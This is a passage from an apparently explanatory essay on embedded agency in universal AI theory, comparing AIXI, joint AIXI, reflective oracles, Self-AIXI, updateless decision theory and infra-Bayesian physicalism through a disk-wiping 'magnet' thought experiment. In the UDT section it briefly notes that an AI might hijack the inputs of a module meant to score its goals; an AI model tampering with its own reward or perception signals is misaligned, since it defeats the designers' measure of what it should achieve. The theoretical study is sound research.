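AIXI is even harder to compute. A quantity is limit computable if some procedure produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, although nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a rescaled version of the mixture is limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's choices are not limit computable, but that the choices of a version that accepts slightly less than the best expected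 reward are.

Even so, f can read a camera. Light from the room reaches the register before the machine starts to calculate, so if the forecasts don't affect anything in view, a program can simulate the laboratory and treat the machine as a warm metal box. The program needs to represent the register but not the later calculations.

Now suppose that a lamp in view of the camera takes, in each frame, whichever state, on or off, the inductor rated as less likely. No program can print this stream. But a program of, say, 61,000 bits could simulate the rest of the laboratory and treat the lamp as a coin toss, which loses one bit per frame. By the general error bound, the inductor's total loss after N frames is at most about N + 61,000 bits. The inductor never learns to predict the lamp, which accounts for at least N of these bits. That leaves at most about 61,000 for all the other pixels, however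 long the camera runs, so the inductor does learn to predict those.

A real machine would run a computable approximation, which has a similar gap. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle itself. If l is 1,000, this is about 10^301 times as long as any of its hypotheses can run, so none of them can simulate it step by step.

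Xia replies that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. This is a good answer when a rough prediction is enough. For example, a program can predict that a machine will guess after someone wipes its disk without reproducing every step of the machine's reasoning. Self-reference isn't the obstacle either, because a program in any sufficiently powerful language can refer to its own source code, as one commenter noted. Another replied that this is not the same as finding the machine running that code in a simulated universe.

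Actions are harder to predict than camera frames because they depend on the forecasts and then affect later frames. A robot's camera often shows its own arm, so predicting the video requires predicting the robot's decisions. AIXI avoids this difficulty by treating its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to simulate the player.

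### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put the agent inside its hypotheses is to make them predict its actions too. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, in the same paper. People had usually assumed it would fail, apparently without proof. Joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff mixture to a single stream of alternating actions and percepts. Programs gain weight when they predict either one well, so a wrong code after a wiped disk now counts as evidence about how the machine works.

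The agent's own choices also become evidence about the world. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In one, the room is about to get warmer and the machine presses a button with probability 90%. In the other, the room is about to get colder and the machine presses the button with probability 10%. The button isn't connected to anything, but pressing it raises the predicted chance of warmth from 50% to 90%, so an agent rewarded for warmth will press it. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, recommends this kind of choice.

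Wyeth and Hutter test the mixture on a simple environment in which each percept is a single bit that copies the action just before it. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this with a small total loss whatever the actions are, because a short program can copy its input. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the copied bit never settles at 1, and its total loss grows without limit. The proof relies on *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies whether Solomonoff induction can learn a rule that governs only some of the bits in a stream.

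The error bound allows this because it applies to actions and percepts together. A predictor that treats actions as coin tosses and predicts that percepts copy them loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 cycles, all on actions, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. If the mixture also loses 1,000 bits on actions, it can lose only the constant on percepts. But an adversary can choose actions that the mixture predicts better than chance. If the mixture loses only 900 bits on actions, the bound allows it to lose another 100 bits on percepts, in addition to the constant. The adversary's sequence has to be uncomputable, since otherwise a finite program would print the whole stream and the mixture's total loss would be finite.

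Rescaling the mixture, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, solves this particular problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled joint mixture eventually learns any computable deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two theorems show that without rescaling, the joint mixture repeatedly gives weight to the possibility that the stream has stopped, though it doesn't favor a rule other than copying. Since the rescaled probability of the right bit approaches 1, the original mixture's probability for the wrong bit must approach 0. In the limit, any probability not given to the right bit is therefore missing, because it belongs to programs that print nothing more. For example, the mixture might give 0.6 to the right bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, with 0.399 missing. Rescaling turns the 0.6 into 0.998.

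Nobody knows whether joint AIXI fails in ordinary environments, because it chooses its own actions and might never produce the sequence an adversary would choose. The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. It also doesn't establish how quickly the mixture learns.

They describe another mixture that contains the same joint programs but adjusts each program's weight only for how well it predicts percepts. This mixture assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns, so it does learn the copying environment. However, its weights again don't reflect the evidence that actions provide about the machine.

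Even with the right weights, joint AIXI would accept the magnet. Joint AIXI improves the agent's model of itself, since its programs could predict that the machine enters wrong codes after a wipe, but the agent's plans don't depend on that model. The planning formula chooses the best action for Tuesday as well as for Monday, so the agent would still expect to enter the right code and receive a reward of 1.1.

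### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Wyeth and Hutter had to treat the actions as adversarial because joint AIXI's behaviour lies outside its class of hypotheses. If the truth is in the class and has positive weight, the mixture has a "grain of truth", and its predictions converge to the true probabilities. AIXI lacks a grain of truth whenever the environment contains another AIXI. Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't help, because an agent with a larger class may make different choices, which may lie outside the larger class. To guarantee a grain of truth, the class must already contain the agents that reason with it.

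Reflective oracles make such a class possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program prints a 1 with probability greater than some number q. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom removes the contradiction that ruled out P. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print a 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes or always answered no, it would be wrong. But if it answers yes with probability one half, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, where either answer is allowed. Similarly, a lamp that uses the oracle to do the opposite of what the inductor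 predicts can end up behaving like a coin toss, to which the inductor correctly assigns a probability of one half.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and later work showed that some are limit computable. An AIXI whose hypotheses may consult such an oracle can model environments that contain other agents of its own kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that don't know in advance which game they are playing.

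Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, partly because a procedure that keeps improving its answers can approximate it. Their main reservation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. Such an agent gains nothing from a faster chip, so the theory can't explain why a real machine would benefit from one.

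### Planning with a model of one's own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the planning step. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. For each action it could take now, it uses the second mixture to predict its later actions, rather than assuming they will be the best ones, and calculates the resulting total reward. It then picks the action with the highest total.

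This could change the decision in the magnet example. If the policy mixture predicts that the machine will guess after a wipe, Self-AIXI values accepting at 0.1001 and refusing at 1, so it refuses. But it first has to learn that it would guess, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI's mixture over policies is separate from its mixture over environments. So if it watches a magnet ruin the judgement of an identical machine across the room, it updates its beliefs about the environment but not its predictions of its own behaviour.

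Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. One assumption is that the mixture over policies learns to predict Self-AIXI's actual policy, which again requires a grain of truth. They didn't construct a class of policies that provides one, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) credits Wyeth with noticing that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions, and avoids them by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI. With a small probability τ, the agent picks at random from all its actions; otherwise it takes its preferred action. With τ = 5% and ten actions, it takes the preferred action 95.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. The paper proves that this version becomes nearly optimal in the long run. The drawback is that the agent will eventually try the magnet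 if it keeps getting the offer.

These theorems describe an agent that always selects its actions according to its definition. If a magnet changes how the machine selects actions, the guarantees don't apply, even though Self-AIXI's planning method suits this case better than AIXI's.

### Universes that include the agent

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have a single mixture over "universes". Each universe assigns probabilities to the whole history of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. What the agent learns about either can change its beliefs about the other.

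Universes in which similar agents share code then have shorter descriptions, and so more weight. Suppose one machine's decision-making takes 5,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated machines take 10,000 bits, but two identical ones take 5,000 plus perhaps 50 for an instruction to use the same code twice. The universe with identical machines therefore has 2^4,950 times the weight of the other, as long as both fit the data. This lets an agent of this kind treat another machine's behaviour as evidence about its own, which Bensinger said AIXI could not do. If it saw a magnet ruin the other machine's judgement, it could learn that a magnet would ruin its own.

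Meulemans and colleagues mainly apply this to cooperation. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its twin's choice.

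The convergence results require a grain of truth, now for the universe as a whole. Meulemans and colleagues provide it by extending reflective oracles to these agents. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. Its hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same inductor. The mixture must also give every possible action nonzero probability after every history, since otherwise the agent couldn't work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take. A class that includes a completely random universe satisfies this condition.

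The agent's planning method also matters. The paper's ideal agent predicts percepts with the full mixture, but replaces the predictions of its own later actions with the policy it is trying to optimize. It would therefore accept the magnet for the same reason as joint AIXI. The paper also describes agents that, like Self-AIXI, plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict their actions after that.

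A universe in this theory is a probability distribution over actions and percepts, so it doesn't have to contain a disk, a chip or any other physical machinery. Like the error bound, the convergence theorem doesn't constrain the structure of the programs that generate these distributions. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, so a magnet rewriting some of those bits is an ordinary event. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

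## Theories that state the link between computation and physics explicitly

A program in the Solomonoff mixture may contain a bridge rule f, but the definition doesn't require one, and every bit used to encode f lowers the program's prior weight. Other theories build in the link between reasoner and world. Two of them start with the reasoner's own source code, which it could simply be given, and have it look for that code in a model of the world.

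### Finding oneself by proof

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. In the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Vladimir Slepnev explained how a proof-based version would work without bridge hypotheses. The agent has a prior over world programs, each of which takes no input and simulates an entire world, including any machine that runs the agent. The agent also has a copy of its own source code, which any program can contain using a standard technique called quining. It doesn't know which part of the simulated world is the agent.

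The agent chooses by trying to prove theorems of the form "if my code maps inputs to outputs in this way, then the world program returns this value", where the value measures how good the world is. Suppose the world program simulates a laboratory in which a machine runs the agent's code on one bit from a light sensor, and the output bit controls a heater. The agent then has four possible maps from input to output. To prove what any of them leads to, it has to notice that certain voltages in the simulation depend on others exactly as its outputs depend on its inputs, so it finds the transistors in the course of the proof. If it finds two machines that run its code, it doesn't need an extra bit to pick one, because its choice determines what both of them do.

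Dai defended this kind of reasoning with an example from number theory. Fermat's Last Theorem is a fact about whole numbers, but it also implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. An algorithm's output is also a logical fact, so an agent can reason from "my code outputs this" to the behaviour of every machine that runs the code.

UDT handles the magnet from the earlier example correctly. The agent evaluates a complete map from records to actions. Once the magnet has erased the code, the machine runs the agent on a record that lacks the code, and the action the map assigns to that record is only a guess. The agent therefore values accepting at 0.1001 and refusing at 1. An anvil is no harder for UDT to handle, because after it falls, nothing in the simulated laboratory depends on the agent's later outputs, and the agent can prove how this affects the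 value of the world.

The drawback is that somebody has to define this value in the terms of the world program. Slepnev considered this a big problem, since people know how they perceive paperclips but not how the base level of reality represents them. A reader suggested scoring worlds by the output of a module that recognises paperclips, with heavy penalties for tampering with it. Slepnev replied that UDT's utility function is a mathematical expression in which nothing can refer to "perception", so the designers would first need a mathematical model of how agents get their percepts. Even then, he wouldn't build an AI on this idea, because the AI might hijack the module's inputs. The proposal therefore still needs f, but in the agent's goals instead of its hypotheses. Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov had looked for a version of UDT with preferences over percepts and hadn't found one. This is a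 serious gap for the laboratory camera, where the whole task is to predict percepts.

Dai thought that UDT had probably solved the problem Bensinger was writing about. Yudkowsky had at first taken UDT to be Cartesian itself, because he had seen a version in which the world program receives the agent as an argument. Slepnev answered that people had been discussing a version without arguments for years. Yudkowsky later agreed that UDT plausibly settles one aspect of how to write bridging laws, but he gave several reasons for not calling it a full solution:

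- His equation for UDT still chooses among maps from sensory sequences to actions, so someone must fix in advance what counts as a sensory sequence. If a technician adds a second camera, it is unclear how to remap the inputs. A reasoner with bridge hypotheses could learn to treat new events in its memory as observations.
- The theory relies on a module for mathematical intuition that nobody has.
- It leaves open which prior over worlds to use, how to recognise a process equivalent to the agent inside one, and how to reason about a world without simulating its atoms.

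Dai replied that a preprocessor could put any sensor's data into a standard format. He also held that reducing one problem to another that needs solving anyway counts as solving it. Bensinger, however, thought merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or helps us understand the original. He didn't understand UDT well enough to tell whether it solved the problem or restated it.

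Under Dai's reduction, a world program doesn't need to include the register's address, so the hypothesis is shorter by the 1,250 bits estimated earlier. But a theorem prover would still have to find the register by reasoning from quantum fields to a particular machine's inputs and outputs.

### The agent as part of the world's state

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) doesn't require the agent to find itself. The paper begins with an agent whose code and memory are stored in the environment, which can overwrite both. At each step, the agent proposes its next code and the environment returns the code it will actually have. A separate device, possibly with infinite computing power, still runs the code. In the final version, the environment also does the computing, and the division into actions and percepts disappears, leaving only a sequence of states of the agent.

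If h is the sequence so far and π is the next state, the value of h is

V(h) = the sum over all π of ρ(π given h) × [γ u(hπ) + V(hπ)].

Here ρ gives the probability of the next state, u measures how good the sequence is, and γ is the weight of the current step. The best agent is the highest-value initial state of at most l bits. Without the limit l, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

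One illustration is a cellular automaton in which u is 1 as long as a certain pattern of the agent's cells, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. An initial pattern with a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step keeps it for about 10 steps on average. One that learns to dodge gliders and reduces the chance to 2% keeps it for about 50, so it ranks higher under the definition.

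This framework treats magnets and faster chips as ordinary transitions under ρ. It has no f because there are no percepts to derive. But whoever evaluates the agent supplies ρ and u. Orseau and Ring point out that the agent need not represent u, and that only the programmers who write its initial state make a genuine choice. The definition ranks the two patterns by how long the heart lasts, so the better one might contain a model of gliders and a rule connecting them to its own cells, or only a set of reflexes that work.

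Yudkowsky's complaint about the agent's separate tape seems too harsh, because in the paper the environment uses that tape like any other part of its working memory, with no special interface, and the boundary between agent and surroundings may blur as soon as they interact. His other complaint, that the paper has no account of bridging laws, is correct.

The generality also causes problems. An environment that contains the agent's code can single it out, so for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the full reward. No agent can match all others in all environments, even in the long run. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether so few assumptions make a useful theory of intelligence. That doubt is reasonable here, because the definition applies to any pattern of bits and gives little idea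 of what a good pattern would contain. In Filan's interview, Kosoy says that the approach "did not really take off".

### Hypotheses about computations and physics together

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel propose to avoid the complexity that bridge rules add, again describes an agent that has hypotheses and learns from percepts. As Kosoy explains in the interview, the agent's hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view. The agent knows its own source code and searches this universe for places where that code is running. It expects to see the inputs that the code receives there.

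This requires a criterion for when a physical universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel define it using three objects. A computational universe, y, assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. The agent hasn't run all these programs, so it is uncertain which y is true. A physical state, φ, comes from a set Φ that can differ between hypotheses, so one hypothesis can be about particles and another about strings. A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about y and φ.

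In a toy case with two programs, A is the agent's code run on the percept "light", and B is the same code run on "dark". Each returns 1 to raise a mechanical arm or 0 to lower it. The set Γ has four members, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is A's output and the second is B's. Suppose the lamp in the room is on and the machine works. The arm then follows A's output, and the hypothesis doesn't restrict B's output.

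If the arm is up, A must have returned 1, but B could have returned either 0 or 1 without any physical difference. The computational universes 10 and 11 are therefore physically indistinguishable. The bridge transform adds the set of these universes, α = {10, 11}, to the description. The universe counts as running A and not B because the members of α agree on A's output but disagree on B's.

The same test gives different results for other hypotheses about the room. In each row of the table, the arm is up.

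| Hypothesis | Output pairs allowed | Programs physics must run | Expected percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, arm follows A | 10, 11 | A | light |
| Lamp off, arm follows B | 01, 11 | B | dark |
| Machine unplugged, arm jammed | 00, 01, 10, 11 | neither | none |

If the agent sees light, it has evidence against the hypothesis that the lamp is off. Kosoy says the agent can more or less ignore a world like the one in the last row, where its code never runs. No hypothesis in the table contains an address for the sensor's register. Computations can also be partly realised. If the arm went up exactly when A and B had different outputs, then α would be {10, 01}, so physics would determine that the outputs differ without determining either one.

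### The bridge transform in symbols

A hypothesis in this theory is a set of "contributions". A contribution resembles a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is any contribution with smaller weights. The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, φ) that satisfy two conditions:

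1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr[χ · (s × id)θ] is in Θ.

The expression in condition 2 applies three operations in order. The first replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and φ unchanged. The second multiplies each triple's weight by χ, which is 1 if the new y is in α and 0 otherwise, so only triples whose new y is in α keep their weight. The third, pr, drops α and leaves weights over pairs (y, φ).

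In effect, s is an arbitrary change to what the programs output. If the change respects the facts that physics has computed, the hypothesis must still allow the result. In the toy case with the lamp on, suppose y = 10, α = {10, 11} and the arm is up. Changing 10 to 11 stays inside α, and the hypothesis allows 11 with the arm up. Changing 10 to 00 leaves α, so the triple loses its weight and can't violate this condition. If α were {10, 00} instead, physics would leave A's output open. Changing 10 to 00 would then stay inside α, but the hypothesis forbids 00 with the arm up, so the transform excludes this triple.

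### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

Suppose the hypothesis were instead an ordinary probability distribution, with a probability of 1/4 for each output pair and the arm still following A. When the arm is up, 10 and 11 each have a weight of 1/4. If physics doesn't run B, α should again be {10, 11}. But if s changes 10 to 11 and leaves everything else unchanged, 11 has a weight of 1/2, twice what the distribution allows, so condition 2 fails.

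Halving the weights would satisfy the condition but lose half of the probability. The only way to keep all of it is to let α contain y alone, which means that physics runs both A and B. The same calculation works for any ordinary distribution, so under the transform every program counts as running in every universe. Kosoy illustrates the difficulty with the sum 2 + 2. The universe always counts as running this computation, because the result is already known and so can't vary independently of physics.

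To represent a program that isn't running, the hypothesis has to leave the program's output open without assigning it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesian theory represents it with a set of distributions, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. The agent needs the same uncertainty about its own behaviour to compare its options.

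Kosoy and Appel had developed such sets to handle a more general problem, that the truth may lie outside everything a reasoner can model. In the interview, Kosoy discusses a stream whose even bits follow a learnable rule and whose odd bits don't match any hypothesis. If an ordinary Bayesian treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when two thirds of them are zeros, it may also fail to learn the rule for the even bits. A reasoner that leaves the odd bits unspecified can still learn that rule. An agent inside the universe is in a similar position because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

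### What the agent controls

The agent compares policies by asking what would follow if its code followed each one. UDT applies each policy to every copy of the code, including copies that someone has given false memories. Kosoy and Appel think this rules out any guarantee of learning, because learning requires trust in one's own memory. In their theory, a policy governs the agent's action after a history only if the history is real, meaning that physics also ran the code at every earlier stage of that history.

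After the disk is wiped, the machine's record on Tuesday shows a Monday on which it never read a code. If the agent never physically ran on that version of Monday, the record is a false memory, and the agent's policy doesn't determine what the machine does next. An agent that judges actions by their worst result should then expect the machine to enter a wrong code and refuse the magnet.

The agent's values are also defined over computations. A selfish agent cares about the histories on which its own code runs, and an agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics used to define diamonds. Because these values aren't defined in terms of Φ, they remain usable if particles turn out to be strings. This avoids the translation from physics to paperclips that UDT requires, but it restricts what the agent can want.

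### Programs the agent would rather not run

In the toy case, {10, 11} is the largest α that the transform allows when the lamp is on and the arm is up. The smaller set {10} also satisfies both conditions, but it means that physics runs B too. The transform therefore sets a minimum on what physics runs but no maximum.

Suppose now that B is some other program, a single machine can run it, and the agent can turn this machine on or off. The table gives the worst-case loss for an agent that wants B either to run or not to run, and loses 1 if it doesn't get what it wants.

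| What the agent wants | Machine off | Machine on |
|---|---|---|
| B should run | 1 | 0 |
| B should not run | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants B to run has a reason to turn the machine on, since every allowed α then fixes B's output. But an agent that wants to prevent B, perhaps because B simulates someone in pain, gains nothing by turning the machine off. B might still be running elsewhere, and the worst case always includes that possibility. The theory therefore works only for preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse, a restriction called the monotonicity limitation. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their formalism seems to place "odd constraints" on the utility function.

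In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version of the theory, which lifts this restriction so that an agent can also prefer that a program not run. Any such version needs both an upper and a lower limit on what physics runs. In the toy case, keeping only the largest α for each position of the arm would be enough. That rule doesn't work for every hypothesis, because there may be no single best α once probabilities are involved. For example, with the ordinary distribution above, the larger set was available only at half the weight.

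### Proofs and hopes

Kosoy and Appel's theorems are about the transform itself. For example, an agent may need to combine several hypotheses that each have their own Φ. It can transform each hypothesis, drop Φ and mix the results, or it can extend all the hypotheses to a common Φ and mix them before applying the transform and dropping Φ. Kosoy and Appel use the first method and prove that the second gives the same answer. The original theory covers finite sets of programs and physical states, with a fixed time horizon.

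They object that bridge rules slow learning, but they haven't proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one. They say improved regret bounds are still to come. The agent's advantages with towels and manipulative simulators also rest on arguments rather than proofs. The argument about towels is fairly strong, for the reasons given earlier, but the one about simulators doesn't cover Wei Dai's replicas, in which the agent would also find its own code.

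A theory must also state or imply the link between computation and physics. In the toy case, Θ included the statement that the arm follows A. For a real machine, a hypothesis about quantum fields would have to imply that some transistors compute what the agent's code computes. This might follow from the laws of physics and the machine's layout, with no extra bits for a register's address, but deriving it would be at least as hard as the proofs that UDT needs.

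### Whether any reasoner can do without bridges

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger admits that bridge hypotheses are awkward. They might be penalised wrongly, and designers might provide a framework for them that fails when someone connects new visual hardware. A physical reasoner that completely understood itself might seem able to drop them, since its percepts are physical events like any others.

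Bensinger doubts this because learning requires one process that supplies information and another that the information changes. If Cai, his imaginary reasoner on the grid, had only the first, it would see colours forever without expecting anything. If it had only the second, its models of the grid would never change. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect colours and discard them. He argues that a single physics doesn't count against this division, any more than a single Earth shows that one leg is best for walking on it.

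The only possible exception he knew of was UDT, which has no hypotheses to update. One reader described another approach, in which the reasoner starts with an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules and maps every later hypothesis onto that model. This removes the separate bridge hypotheses, but the reasoner then depends on whatever its designers put in the innate model.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism came later and is a better test of Bensinger's doubt. Its agent has no hypothesis about which register supplies its percepts, and it can follow its code from one machine to another without learning a new rule. But it still connects percepts to physics through a fixed principle, which is that its percepts are the inputs its code receives. No evidence can change this principle, so in Bensinger's terms it is a bridge axiom. It is much safer than an axiom about voltages or cameras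 because it doesn't mention any hardware, but it depends on the agent having the right source code. If a technician patches the software without updating the copy that the agent consults, the agent will look for a program that may no longer be running anywhere.
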